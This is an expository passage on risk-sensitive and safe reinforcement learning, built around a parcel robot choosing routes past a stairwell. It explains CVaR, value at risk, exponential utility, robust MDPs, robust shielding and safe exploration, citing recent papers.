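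When β is small, the score is close to $\mathbb{E}[G] - \frac{\beta}{2}\mathrm{Var}(G)$. With β = 0.1, route C scores 9.83, and the approximation gives 9.85. With β = 1, the approximation gives 9.41, but the true score is 4.60, which is lower than route A's. The robot switches from route C to route B at a β of about 0.52.

At β = 1, no reward for success is large enough to make the robot choose route C. Increasing the reward from 10 to a million raises the score only from 4.60 to 4.61, because the 1 per cent chance of a fall already accounts for nearly all of the average inside the logarithm. But if the robot fell on only one crossing in 10,000, route C would score 8.84 and the robot would take it. Exponential utility is also closely related mathematically to planning for the worst case.

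### The worst fraction of runs

Value at risk (VaR) is a quantile of the return. At level $\alpha$, it is the lowest return $z$ such that at least a fraction $\alpha$ of runs do no better than $z$:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(G) = \min\{z : \Pr(G \le z) \ge \alpha\}.$$

For route C, the value at risk is 0 at the 1 per cent level and 10 at the 2 per cent level. The 2 per cent value would still be 10 if a fall had a return of −1,000, because a quantile does not depend on how bad the outcomes beyond it are. Chance constraints likewise do not account for how bad a violation is.

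Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages over the whole of the worst fraction. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, define it as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_u(G)\,du.$$

At $\alpha = 1$ this is the ordinary mean, and as $\alpha$ approaches zero it approaches the worst possible return. Route B has a CVaR of 8 at every level. Route C's depends heavily on how many runs count as the worst ones:

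| Worst fraction of runs | Share of these that are falls on route C | CVaR of route C | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | all | 0 | B |
| 2% | one half | 5 | B |
| 5% | one fifth | 8 | tie |
| 10% | one tenth | 9 | C |

An agent that judges routes by the worst 10 per cent of its runs still takes the route that destroys the robot once in a hundred crossings. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) lists a compromise that mixes the mean with CVaR. With equal weights on the two, the robot switches to route C at a CVaR level of about 2.6 per cent.

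A common shortcut defines CVaR as the average return among runs at or below the value at risk. This works for continuous distributions but fails here. Route C's value at risk at the 5 per cent level is 10, and no run returns more than 10, so the shortcut averages every run and gives 9.9. Averaging only the runs strictly below 10 gives 0.

An equivalent definition is the lowest expected return that an adversary could cause by multiplying the probability of any outcome by up to $1/\alpha$, as long as the probabilities still add up to 1. At the 5 per cent level, the adversary can raise the chance of a fall from 1 to 20 per cent, which brings the expected return down to 8.

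Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, propose testing such measures against axioms. They imagine an agency that makes a robot's owner deposit enough money to cover the robot's possible costs, and ask what rules a sensible deposit should follow. Four of their six axioms define what finance calls a coherent risk measure:

- If one robot costs at least as much as another in every circumstance, its deposit is at least as large.
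- A fixed extra charge raises the deposit by the same amount.
- Doubling every cost doubles the deposit.
- The deposit for two robots together is no larger than the sum of their separate deposits.

The other two axioms require that when two costs rise and fall together, the risk of their sum equals the sum of their risks, and that risk depends only on the probability distribution of the cost. CVaR satisfies all six axioms, as do the mean and the worst case. Variance fails the first, as the fourth route showed.

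Value at risk fails the rule about two robots. Suppose two robots cross independently by route C, and the level is 1.5 per cent. Each has a 1 per cent chance of falling, so each has a value at risk of 10. The chance that at least one falls is 1.99 per cent, so their combined return has a value at risk of 10 instead of 20, the sum of their separate values. The pair looks worse than the two robots do separately, even though neither makes the other more likely to fall. Majumdar and Pavone note that the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, replaced value at risk with CVaR for market risk in 2014.

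Route A is not optimal under any of these objectives, at any level of risk aversion, because route B always has the higher return. The return does not count the two bumps on route B.

### When the return does not record the danger

The bumps are a mild case of a problem that Geibel and Wysotzki examined in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*. In their example, a chemical plant may explode if its temperature or pressure rises too high. The return is the plant's yield, and they think it inappropriate for the return to also reflect the harm from an explosion, especially when people could die.

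Their first test is a six-by-six grid. The 11 squares along two edges are error states, which end the run. One goal is beside them and a second is in the far corner. Each move goes in an unintended direction with probability 0.21. Reaching a goal earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and the discount factor is 0.9.

Every policy in this grid has the same worst outcome, because any agent may slip into an error state and end with a return of zero. Considering only the worst case therefore gives no reason to prefer one policy to another. Variance doesn't reliably separate safe policies from unsafe ones either. A policy that heads for the error states as fast as possible has no higher variance than one that heads for a goal, and a policy that nearly always fails has low variance because its return is nearly always zero. An objective that subtracts variance from the mean return would still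 reject that policy here, but only because an agent that fails gets no reward.

In their second test, which removes that protection, an agent controls the outflow of a tank with random inflow over 16 steps. The reward depends only on how close the outflow stays to a target of 0.8, while the tank's level has to stay between 0.25 and 0.75. An agent that always chooses 0.8 earns the best possible return in every run, so its return has zero variance, however often the tank overflows or runs low. Geibel and Wysotzki tried an earlier algorithm whose risk parameter ranges from risk-seeking to risk-averse. Changing the parameter made no difference to the result, because the returns did not reflect the risk of the tank overflowing or running low.

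They instead define the risk of a state, $\rho^\pi(s)$, as the probability of ever reaching an error state from it, similar to the violation probability that RESPO estimates. This risk does not depend on the reward. The algorithm maximises $\xi V^\pi(s) - \rho^\pi(s)$, where $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from $s$. It starts with the weight $\xi$ at zero, which gives the policy with the least risk, and raises $\xi$ until the risk in some state passes a threshold. For any fixed $\xi$, the objective trades risk against return, and the threshold turns it into a chance constraint.

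In the grid, with a risk threshold of 0.13, the policy with the highest return had an average value of 0.46 but exceeded the threshold in two squares. The policy with the least risk had a value of 0.442 and exceeded the threshold in none of the 25 squares outside the error states. From some squares, it led the agent to the farther goal to keep it away from the edge. The algorithm stopped at a weight of 0.64, with a policy between these two.

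In the tank task, with violations allowed in 10 per cent of runs, the learned controller's total squared deviation from the target averaged 0.02, against 0.048 for an earlier analytical method. The learned controller did better partly because it could react to the tank's level, while the analytical one fixed its outflows in advance. When the learner also had to fix its outflows in advance, its deviation was 0.062. García and Fernández note a practical drawback of learning this kind of risk, which is that the agent has to visit error states repeatedly, and for a helicopter that means repeated crashes.

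### Limiting the tail of the cost

Designers who already record harm as a separate cost can constrain the CVaR of that cost. The average cost of the highest-cost runs must then stay within a budget. Over the worst 10 per cent of crossings, route C has an average cost of 10 and route B an average cost of 2. A budget of 2 on this average allows routes A and B, while the same budget on the ordinary expected cost would allow all three.

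If the average cost over the worst 10 per cent of runs is within the budget, at most 10 per cent of runs can exceed it. A CVaR constraint is therefore a cautious approximation of a chance constraint on total cost. Satisfying the chance constraint does not guarantee that the CVaR constraint is met. Route C exceeds the budget of 2 on only 1 per cent of crossings, well within a 10 per cent cap, but its CVaR is five times the budget.

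Most algorithms that constrain the tail use CVaR. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Value-at-Risk Constrained Policy Optimization*, argue that value at risk is easier to interpret when failure is a yes-or-no matter. Their method first appeared in January 2026 and now goes by the name Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization, or Canary. It aims to keep $\Pr(X > d) \le \varepsilon$, where $X$ is the total cost of a run. This probability is hard to optimise directly, because it gives the learner no signal until a run crosses the threshold. The method uses Cantelli's inequality instead, which holds for any distribution with mean $\mu$ below $d$ and variance $\sigma^2$:

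$$\Pr(X \ge d) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + (d - \mu)^2}.$$

If the right-hand side is at most $\varepsilon$, the policy meets the constraint. The agent can satisfy it by lowering its average cost, by making its cost more predictable, or both. To estimate the variance, it has to know the cost so far, $y_t$, because without discounting the square of the total is

$$X^2 = \sum_t \left(c_t^2 + 2 y_t c_t\right).$$

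Tangri and Calliess therefore add $y_t$ to the state, much as Sauté RL adds the remaining budget. When the average cost exceeds $d$, the inequality no longer applies, and the algorithm first works on lowering the average.

The bound can be much higher than the true probability. Route C has a mean cost of 1 and a variance of 99. The probability that its cost exceeds a threshold of 50 is 1 per cent, but the bound is 4 per cent. Judged by the bound, Route C would pass a cap of 5 per cent but fail a cap of 2 per cent, even though its true probability is below both.

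Tangri and Calliess use the updates of Constrained Policy Optimization and prove a similar bound on how far one update can violate the surrogate constraint. Their bound has the same large multiplying factor as the original, plus terms divided by $\varepsilon$, so the guarantee weakens as the cap gets stricter.

They tested the method in two simulated tasks, with five training runs each. In IcyLake, an agent crosses a four-by-four grid of tiles, and the 95th percentile of its total cost must stay below 15. Each tile of deep snow adds 2 to the cost. Each tile of ice adds 0.5, plus another 10 if the agent slips, which has a 10 per cent chance of happening, so ice adds only 1.5 on average. Ignoring discounting, six tiles of snow always add up to 12, while six tiles of ice average 9 but exceed 15 on about 11 per cent of crossings. The agent trained with Constrained Policy Optimization, which limited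 the average cost, crossed on the ice. A method that limited CVaR met the constraint on average but still had violations. Only the agent trained with the new method switched entirely to snow.

In EcoAnt, a simulated four-legged robot has to run forward without emptying its battery, and at most 10 per cent of runs may end with it empty. With a battery of 500 units, which made the starting policy safe, the new method never exceeded this limit during training, but both constrained alternatives did. The new method's agent left its whole allowance unused, which shows how cautious the bound is. With 50 units, where the agents started unsafe, the new method was the only one that controlled battery use and still performed competitively.

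### Estimating a tail from few runs

Tangri and Calliess also explain why limits on the tail are hard to learn. A learner estimates each quantity from a batch of runs, and most runs contribute nothing to an estimate of the tail. Suppose there are 1,000 runs, every run has some cost, the cap is 1 per cent, and the current policy exceeds the threshold in 0.5 per cent of runs:

| Quantity | Runs that contribute | Expected number |
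|---|---|---|
| Probability of a violation | Those over the threshold | 5 |
| CVaR over the worst 1% | Those in the worst 1% | 10 |
| Mean and variance | Those with any cost | 1,000 |

Under their assumptions, the variance of an estimate divided by the square of its true value is roughly inversely proportional to the number of contributing runs. Tightening the cap tenfold reduces the second number to 1 but leaves the third unchanged.

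The mean and variance have an advantage only when costs build up gradually. A battery drains a little on every run, so the agent can detect that it is nearly empty. Route C gives no such warning, because 99 crossings out of 100 cost nothing and the other, a fall, costs 100. All three estimates then depend on the same few falls. A record of 100 crossings has a 37 per cent chance of containing no falls, and CVaR computed from such a record would be 10 at every level, the best possible score.

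### A plan that stops being best midway

An agent that maximises CVaR can later prefer a different plan to the one it chose, even if it knows the probabilities perfectly. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) calls a policy time-consistent if, at every stage and given everything that has happened, the rest of the policy is still optimal. Policies that maximise expected return meet this condition, but those that maximise CVaR may not.

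*Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives an example with two decisions, in which the agent cares about the worst 10 per cent of outcomes. Its first move leads to a return of 2 with probability 0.9 and to a second decision with probability 0.1. At the second decision, the agent can choose a safe action that returns 0 or a gamble that returns 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1.

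| Plan for the second decision | CVaR at the start | CVaR at the second decision |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 0 | 0 |
| Gamble | 0.7 | −2 |

At the start, the worst 10 per cent of runs are exactly those that reach the second decision. The agent therefore averages over all the outcomes there and plans to gamble, because the gamble has the better average. Once it reaches that decision, it considers only the worst 10 per cent of the remaining outcomes, where the gamble gives −2, so it takes the safe action instead.

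One remedy is to adjust the level during the run so that the agent keeps to its original plan. In the example, the level rises from 10 per cent to 100 per cent when the agent reaches the second decision. This makes the plan consistent, but the agent becomes indifferent to risk just after it has had bad luck, like the rover that drove on after a bad terrain reading.

The other remedy, nested CVaR, works backwards from the end of the run and applies CVaR at every step to the next step's scores. It is consistent, but its caution compounds, so after three steps at 10 per cent the score can depend on the worst run in a thousand. In a longer version of their example, Gagne and Dayan find that the nested agent accepts a sure loss of 4 to avoid a tiny chance of losing 5.

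*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reports that, under fairly general assumptions, exponential utility is the only risk measure that depends solely on the distribution of returns and can be computed consistently step by step. If the measure must also be coherent, only the mean and the worst case qualify.

Discounting complicates exponential utility too. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) notes that the best policy may have to change over time. Returns $t$ steps ahead are scaled by $\gamma^t$, so the agent's effective risk aversion at that point is $\beta\gamma^t$. *Beyond Expectation* (2026) also describes this decline. With β = 1 and γ = 0.99, effective risk aversion falls to 0.37 after 100 steps. A robot that refused route C at the start of its run would accept it by then, because route C becomes acceptable once risk aversion falls below 0.52.

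Many researchers working on CVaR built on a 2015 algorithm that adds the current risk level to the state. It was meant to find the best policy for every starting risk level at once, but other researchers found in 2023 that it can return a suboptimal policy. Godbout and Durand traced the fault to the way the algorithm scores a policy. A correct score needs risk levels for later states that are consistent with one another, and for some policies no such assignment exists. The algorithm's score is then higher than the policy's true CVaR, so the policy looks safer than it is. Godbout and Durand also constructed a problem in which no single policy of this kind is best at every starting level, and recommend training a separate policy for each level that designers care about.

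## Planning for the worst case

A planner can prepare for the worst case alone, rather than average over the worst runs as CVaR does. "Worst case" can mean either the worst outcome that chance allows or the worst model in a set of possible models of the world. A planner that prepares for the worst model still averages over chance within that model. García and Fernández call both the worst-case criterion, but the parcel robot takes route B under one and route C under the other.

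### The worst outcome

Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, warned that expected value can be a treacherous guide and proposed the minimax criterion as an alternative. Heger's version minimises the highest possible cost. In terms of return, the agent solves

$$\max_\pi \min_{\omega \in \Omega^\pi} G(\omega),$$

where $\Omega^\pi$ is the set of runs that can occur under policy $\pi$.

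In Heger's example, one policy has an expected return of $311 + 2\gamma$ and a worst return of $44 + 2\gamma$, while a second policy guarantees $310 + 2\gamma$. An agent that maximises expected return chooses the first policy, gaining 1 on average but risking a return 266 lower. An agent that follows the minimax criterion chooses the second. Under the same criterion, the parcel robot takes route B, because its worst return there is 8, compared with 6 on route A and 0 on route C.

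Heger also gave a learning rule. Ordinary Q-learning keeps a score $Q(s,a)$ for each action in each state and moves it part of the way towards each new result, so that good and bad results average out. Heger's $\hat{Q}$-learning keeps the lowest result instead:

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) \leftarrow \min\left\{\hat{Q}(s,a),\ r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat{Q}(s',a')\right\}.$$

The scores have to start high, because they can only go down. Suppose the parcel robot starts with a score of 20 for each route and always takes the route with the highest score. It tries each route once, and if it does not fall, the scores drop to 6, 8 and 10. It then repeats route C until its first fall, which takes about 100 crossings on average. The robot has to fall once before it switches to route B, but only once, because the score for route C then drops to 0 and stays there.

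The worst-case criterion ignores how likely the worst outcome is, so it cannot rank policies that have the same worst outcome, as in Geibel and Wysotzki's grid. Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002) call the criterion "typically too restrictive" in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*.

Gaskett (2003) tested Heger's rule in a simulated world with a cliff and random movements. According to García and Fernández, Gaskett found that the rule's extreme pessimism could do more harm than good. Heger had already proposed a milder criterion, which ignores the lowest returns if their combined probability is below a chosen level. Like value at risk, this criterion makes route C look perfect once the level is above 1 per cent.

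Gaskett's own remedy blends the best and worst next actions, with a weight $b$ between 0 and 1:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma\left((1-b)\max_{a'} Q(s',a') + b\min_{a'} Q(s',a')\right) - Q(s,a)\right].$$

Here $\alpha$ is a step size, and $b = 0$ gives ordinary Q-learning. With $b = 0.5$, the agent was about as pessimistic as under Heger's rule, though it sometimes reached the goal, which it never did under Heger's.

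*Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains* (Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues, 2019) treats the weight in a similar rule as the probability that an attacker takes control at the next step and picks the worst action. Suppose the best action beside a cliff is worth 10 and stepping off is worth −100. With a weight of 0.1, standing beside the cliff is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so the agent learns to keep away from the edge, even if it never experiences an attack. The same method can also model random failures.

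The blended rule protects against a bad next action, whereas Heger's rule protects against bad luck. The parcel robot makes only one decision per crossing, so it has no next action for an attacker to choose. Route C therefore scores 9.9 under the blended rule for every value of $b$, and the robot takes that route.

### The worst model

Planning for the worst outcome needs no probabilities, but most other methods rely on estimates such as route C's fall probability of 0.01, which could be wrong. A robust Markov decision process replaces the single transition function with a set $\mathcal{P}$ of possible ones, often called the uncertainty set. If $J(\pi, P)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ when $P$ is the true transition function, the agent solves

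$$\max_\pi \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} J(\pi, P).$$

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* traces the idea back to 1973, but it became an active research field only in the mid-2000s. Two 2005 papers, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui, are standard references. Iyengar's stated aim, which Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez quote, was to make the best policy less sensitive to ambiguity in the transition probabilities.

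Suppose the designers know only that the fall probability on route C is between 0.001 and 0.05:

| Route | Worst return | Expected return under the worst model | Expected cost under the worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 9.5 | 5 |

A robot that plans for the worst outcome takes route B, while one that plans for the worst model takes route C. Under the worst model in its set, the second robot falls on one crossing in 20, so route C still has an expected return of 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. This robot would abandon route C only if the set included fall probabilities above 0.2. If the designers allowed every probability from 0 to 1, the worst model would make a fall certain, and both robots would take route B.

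### The robust Bellman equation

A planner can solve many robust problems by working backwards from later states to earlier ones. Let $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ be the possible probability distributions over the next state after action $a$ in state $s$. The robust Bellman equation is

$$V(s) = \max_a \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} P(s')\left[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\right].$$

For each action, the planner finds the distribution that gives the lowest value, then chooses the action whose lowest value is highest. It can start with any guess for $V$ and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$.

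In the equation, an imaginary adversary chooses the model by picking a transition distribution separately for each state and action. This is accurate only if the choice for one state and action does not restrict the choices for others, an assumption called (s,a)-rectangularity. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for $L_\infty$ Robust MDPs* (2026) describes it as an environment that chooses the transition after observing the agent's action. Randomising therefore gives the agent no advantage, and some optimal policy takes one fixed action in each state.

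A weaker assumption, s-rectangularity, keeps the adversary's choices in different states independent but lets the transition probabilities for different actions in the same state depend on each other. The adversary then has to choose these probabilities before seeing the agent's action, so the agent may do better by randomising.

Real uncertainties are often linked across states. Suppose a route passes two landings, and cleaners wax one of them each night. Waxing raises the chance of a fall at that landing from 0.001 to 0.05. The probability of a fall on the route is then 1 − 0.999 × 0.95, or about 5.1 per cent. A rectangular set leaves out this link and allows both landings to be waxed at once, which raises the probability to 9.75 per cent. The resulting plan is still safe to rely on, but it is more cautious than necessary.

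Dropping the assumption makes the problem much harder. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* proves that the general form of the robust Bellman equation is correct for every choice of rewards, starting states and discount factor only if the set is s-rectangular, or becomes so once all mixtures of its models are added. For general sets, even calculating the worst expected return of one fixed policy is NP-hard. The proof shows that this calculation could be used to decide whether a network of one-way links has a tour that visits every point exactly once before returning to the start, which is a known NP-hard problem. The agent moves through the network with no choices and earns a reward only at its starting point, so the adversary tries to keep it away for as long as possible. A constraint links the adversary's choices so that the return reaches a certain minimum only if such a tour exists.

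The best policy may also need memory. In another of the work's examples, one of two actions always leads to a reward and the other never does, but the agent does not know which is which. A policy without memory can do no better than toss a coin every time, while one with memory can toss a coin once, see the result and choose correctly from then on. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the policy with memory has a worst expected return of 4.29, against 2.37 for repeated coin tosses. This advantage disappears if the designers add the models in between, because in one of them both actions lead to the reward half the time and the agent has nothing to learn.

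Rectangular problems also vary in difficulty, depending on how the designers limit the distance between the true probabilities and the estimated ones. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with $L_p$ Uncertainty Sets* (2026) proves that a standard algorithm is efficient when the limit applies to the largest change in any one probability or to the sum of all the changes. It also proves hardness results for some other measures of distance. All of these results assume a fixed discount factor.

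When there are too many states for such calculations, researchers can train an adversary alongside the agent. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez describe methods in which the adversary learns to change the environment to lower the agent's reward, while the agent learns to cope with the changes. Designers train the two in turns and have to keep them evenly matched.

### Models outside the set

A robust plan's guarantee holds only if the true model is in the set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* includes a version of this guarantee for sets that designers build from data. If the designers' procedure produces a set containing the true model with probability 0.95, the chosen policy's true expected return is at least its calculated worst-case value with probability 0.95 or more.

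Planning for the worst case can help when the data contain no accidents. Suppose the parcel robot has crossed by route C 100 times without falling. A simple estimate puts the fall probability at zero, but a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0 to about 3.6 per cent, so the worst model still includes a substantial risk of falling.

The designers get this protection only because they listed a fall as a possible outcome. If nobody knows about the stairwell, the set of probabilities won't account for a fall there. The set can also be too narrow. If the true fall probability were 0.3, route C would have an expected return of 7, which is worse than route B, but a planner using the range from 0.001 to 0.05 would still choose route C.

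### Exponential utility as a worst case

Robust planning permits some models and excludes all others. A softer version lets the adversary choose any probabilities for the outcomes that the original model allows, but adds a penalty to the score for moving away from that model. Exponential utility turns out to be exactly this kind of worst case:

$$U_\beta(G) = \min_Q \left\{\mathbb{E}_Q[G] + \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q, P)\right\}.$$

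Here $P$ gives the original probabilities of the outcomes and $Q$ gives the adversary's. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(Q,P) = \sum_i q_i \ln(q_i/p_i)$, measures how far $Q$ is from $P$ and is zero when they are the same. A higher $\beta$ reduces the adversary's penalty for departing from $P$, so the agent has to prepare for worse models.

For route C, the adversary's best choices are:

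| Risk aversion $\beta$ | Adversary's fall probability | Expected return | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7% | 9.73 | 0.10 | 9.83 |
| 1 | 99.6% | 0.04 | 4.56 | 4.60 |

The scores match those the exponential formula gave for the same route. At $\beta = 1$, the robot plans almost as if it were certain to fall, which is why no reward for success could make it take that route.

For a run with many steps, the penalty splits into a separate penalty for each step. This makes exponential utility easier to compute than CVaR, whose adversary faces a limit on the probability of whole runs. That limit links the adversary's choices at different steps, so the set of allowed choices is not rectangular. Nested CVaR applies the limit separately at each step, which makes the set rectangular.

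The adversary in the exponential formula cannot assign positive probability to an outcome that $P$ rules out, because the penalty would be infinite. Exponential utility therefore protects an agent against misjudged probabilities, but not against outcomes that its model leaves out.

### Robust budgets

Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez treat robust and constrained objectives as separate criteria, but designers can combine them. A robust constrained problem requires the policy to stay within its cost budget under every model in the set:

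$$\max_\pi \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} J(\pi, P) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} J_c(\pi, P) \le d.$$

With a budget of 1, the parcel robot could take route C when the probability of a fall there was known to be 0.01. If that probability can be as high as 0.05, the worst-case expected cost is 5, so route C is over budget. Always taking route B is also over budget, at a cost of 2. The best policy is to toss a coin between routes A and B, which gives an expected return of 7 and an expected cost of 1.

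For the parcel robot, the highest fall probability is the worst case for both return and cost. In other problems, one model may give the worst return and another the worst cost, so an algorithm has to consider both.

Researchers have extended Lagrangian methods to robust constrained problems. According to *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026), such methods often work well in practice but cannot guarantee safety throughout training.

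### Robust shielding

In June 2026, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues proposed enforcing a robust constraint with a shield, which restricts the agent to choices that keep it safe enough. Most earlier shields needed exact transition probabilities for everything that affects safety, but this one works with a set of possible transition probabilities. Designers write the safety requirement as a rule about the whole run, such as never entering the stairwell. They then impose a joint chance constraint, which caps the probability of breaking that rule under the worst model in the set.

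The shield first calculates the lowest risk that the agent can achieve from each state, assuming the worst model:

$$m(s) = \min_a \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} P(s')\,m(s'),$$

with $m(s) = 1$ wherever the agent has already broken the rule. It then gives the agent a risk budget equal to the cap. At each step, the agent chooses an action, possibly at random, and assigns a new budget to each state that could follow. Each new budget must be at least $m(s')$, and their average under the worst model must not exceed the current budget.

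Suppose the parcel robot's cap is 0.005, and the fall probability on route C may be as high as 0.05. The shield lets the robot take route C on at most one crossing in ten, since 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. When the designers knew that the fall probability was 0.01, the same cap allowed route C on half of all crossings.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield permits meets the cap under every model in the set. If the shield uses the exact value of $m$, it also loses none of the return available to safe policies, under mild assumptions. An approximation that never underestimates $m$ preserves safety but may lose some return.

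To apply the shield to an unknown environment, the researchers sample each action in each state many times and calculate a confidence interval for every transition probability. If all the intervals contain the true values, the agent is safe both while it learns with the shield and afterwards. But sampling can't prove that an unseen transition is impossible, so the researchers must know in advance either which transitions are possible or the smallest probability a possible transition can have.

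The researchers tested the method on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and a Pacman game, taking between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action. They compared it with a shield that treated the estimated probabilities as exact.

- With small and moderate samples, the shield based on exact estimates often broke the safety requirement, even when it earned high rewards.
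- The robust shields met the requirement wherever the researchers could build them. In one version of Pacman, small samples left so much uncertainty that no policy could meet the cap under the worst model.
- As the samples grew, the robust shields' rewards approached those of a shield that knew the true probabilities.

Each measured safety rate comes from 15 test episodes, averaged over three training runs. Even 45 episodes without a violation would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the violation rate was below about 6.4 per cent, so the main evidence that the method is safe comes from the proofs.

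The samples came from a simulator, where trying a dangerous action does no damage. The guarantee does not cover collecting these samples, because it begins only once the shield is in place. To estimate route C's risk on real hardware, the designers would first have to send robots past the stairwell without a shield.

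## Safety while learning and safety of the trained policy

Designers who send robots past an unguarded stairwell to collect data may end up with a safe policy, but the learning that produced it was not safe. Suppose training produces the policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n$ in turn, and $\Pi_{\text{safe}}$ is the set of policies that meet some constraint. Zhao and colleagues distinguish two requirements:

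$$\text{Safe after training:} \quad \pi_n \in \Pi_{\text{safe}}$$

$$\text{Safe during training:} \quad \pi_i \in \Pi_{\text{safe}} \ \text{ for every } i \le n$$

They apply these definitions to limits at every step, but $\Pi_{\text{safe}}$ can come from any constraint, such as an expected budget, a chance constraint or a cap on the CVaR of cost. Designers therefore have to choose the timing as well as the constraint. Suppose the parcel robot makes 1,000 crossings during training:

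| Constraint | Every policy must meet it | Only the trained policy must meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of at most 1 | Up to 10 falls expected in training, then up to 1 per 100 crossings | Any number of falls in training, then up to 1 per 100 crossings |
| Cost of at most 1 at each step | No falls | Any number of falls in training, then none |

A weak constraint can permit failures indefinitely, even if the policy meets it from the start of training. For example, a robot that meets the expected budget from its first crossing can keep falling for as long as it works. A robot that meets the step limit only after training may fall while it learns, but it never falls afterward.

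### When deployment differs from training

If nothing changes after training, a learner that was safe throughout training ends with a safe policy, because $\pi_n$ is one of the policies it used. If conditions change, neither kind of safety implies the other. Suppose the parcel robot learns to use route C in a dry month, when it cannot slip, and is then deployed in a wet one. Its trained policy is now dangerous, even though every policy it used in training was safe. Another robot may fall 10,000 times in a simulator while learning to take route A, and then never fall in the building.

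Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested eight safe learning algorithms on simulated patients with diabetes. The patients differed in ways the agent could not observe, such as how strongly they responded to insulin. Policies that met their constraints on the training patients often violated safety requirements on new patients, across the diabetes types, age groups and families of algorithms tested.

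The researchers then added a filter that ran while the policy was in use. A learned model predicted how each likely action would affect the patient's blood sugar, and the filter made actions with dangerous predicted effects less likely to be chosen. This increased the time patients spent in the healthy range by 13 to 14 per cent for PPO-Lagrangian and Constrained Policy Optimization. The filter does not guarantee safety, because its penalties are finite and a risky action can still be chosen.

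Safe behavior in training may also depend on a safeguard that is later removed. In *Guardian* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a learner may propose any action, and a guard replaces each forbidden one with the nearest action that a known safety rule permits. Every action the agent carries out in training therefore obeys the rule, but the learner's own policy may still propose forbidden actions. If designers deploy that policy without the guard, the safety record from training is little evidence of how safely it will act.

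### The cost of evidence

Suppose the designers want 95 per cent confidence that the parcel robot's fall probability on a route is below 1 per cent. If the true probability were 1 per cent, the chance of $n$ crossings without a fall would be $0.99^n$. This first drops below 5 per cent at $n = 299$, so they need 299 crossings without a fall. But if the true probability is 1 per cent, as on route C, the robot would fall about three times on average in that many crossings, so the test would probably destroy a robot in revealing the danger.

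This test is acceptable in a simulator. But a physical robot that has to be safe during training must meet the constraint from the first of the 299 crossings, before the test has produced any evidence. The test also covers only one policy. If the learner updates its policy 1,000 times and the designers test every version separately, they need 299,000 crossings without a fall. Showing that the fall probability is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 such crossings for each version.

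### Why safe learning cannot start from nothing

If the parcel robot knows nothing about its three routes, whichever one it tries first could lead into a stairwell. This is a version of the "Heaven or Hell" problem of Plaut and colleagues. An algorithm that has to be safe in every possible building therefore cannot choose any route. Staying put solves the problem only if the robot already knows something about the building, namely that staying put is safe.

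If an agent can discover a danger only by trying the action, even a better learning algorithm cannot keep it from encountering that danger first. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call safety without prior knowledge "generally ill-posed", because designers cannot certify any policy as safe without assuming something about how the world behaves.

That knowledge can come from several sources, each with its own assumptions:

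| Source | How it helps | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| A safe starting policy | The agent has something safe to do from the first step | Somebody has established that the policy is safe in the real environment |
| Smoothness | A measurement in one place limits the danger nearby | Danger changes gradually, at a known maximum rate |
| A model or simulator | The agent can test an action before taking it | The model's errors are small or have a known bound |
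| Past data | The agent learns from risks already taken | The data cover the relevant dangers, and the world has not changed |
| A teacher | A person prevents dangerous actions | The person recognises the danger in time |

A smoothness assumption lets a robot infer which unmeasured places are safe. Suppose a robot can stand on slopes of up to 10 degrees, measures a slope of 4 degrees, and knows that the slope changes by at most 2 degrees per metre. Everywhere within 3 metres is then safe, and a new measurement at the edge of that area may extend it. The stairwell violates this assumption because the floor is harmless up to the edge and the cost jumps to 100 just beyond it. The designers would have to give the robot a quantity that changes gradually, such as its distance from the edge.

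*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) combines smoothness with noisy measurements. The agent may enter only states that its confidence bounds certify as safe, and this set gradually grows as it takes measurements. The paper proves an upper bound on the number of steps in this exploration phase. The bound is proportional to the number of states and to the number of measurements needed near each one.

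An agent that starts with a safe policy could follow it forever and learn nothing new. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026) lets the agent mix a safe policy with a more rewarding one and raise the more rewarding policy's share in stages. With a chosen probability, every mixture used in the testing phase satisfies the constraint. The parcel robot could begin with route A and take route C on 10 per cent of crossings. Its expected cost would be 0.1, well within a budget of 0.5, but its first crossing by route C could still destroy it.

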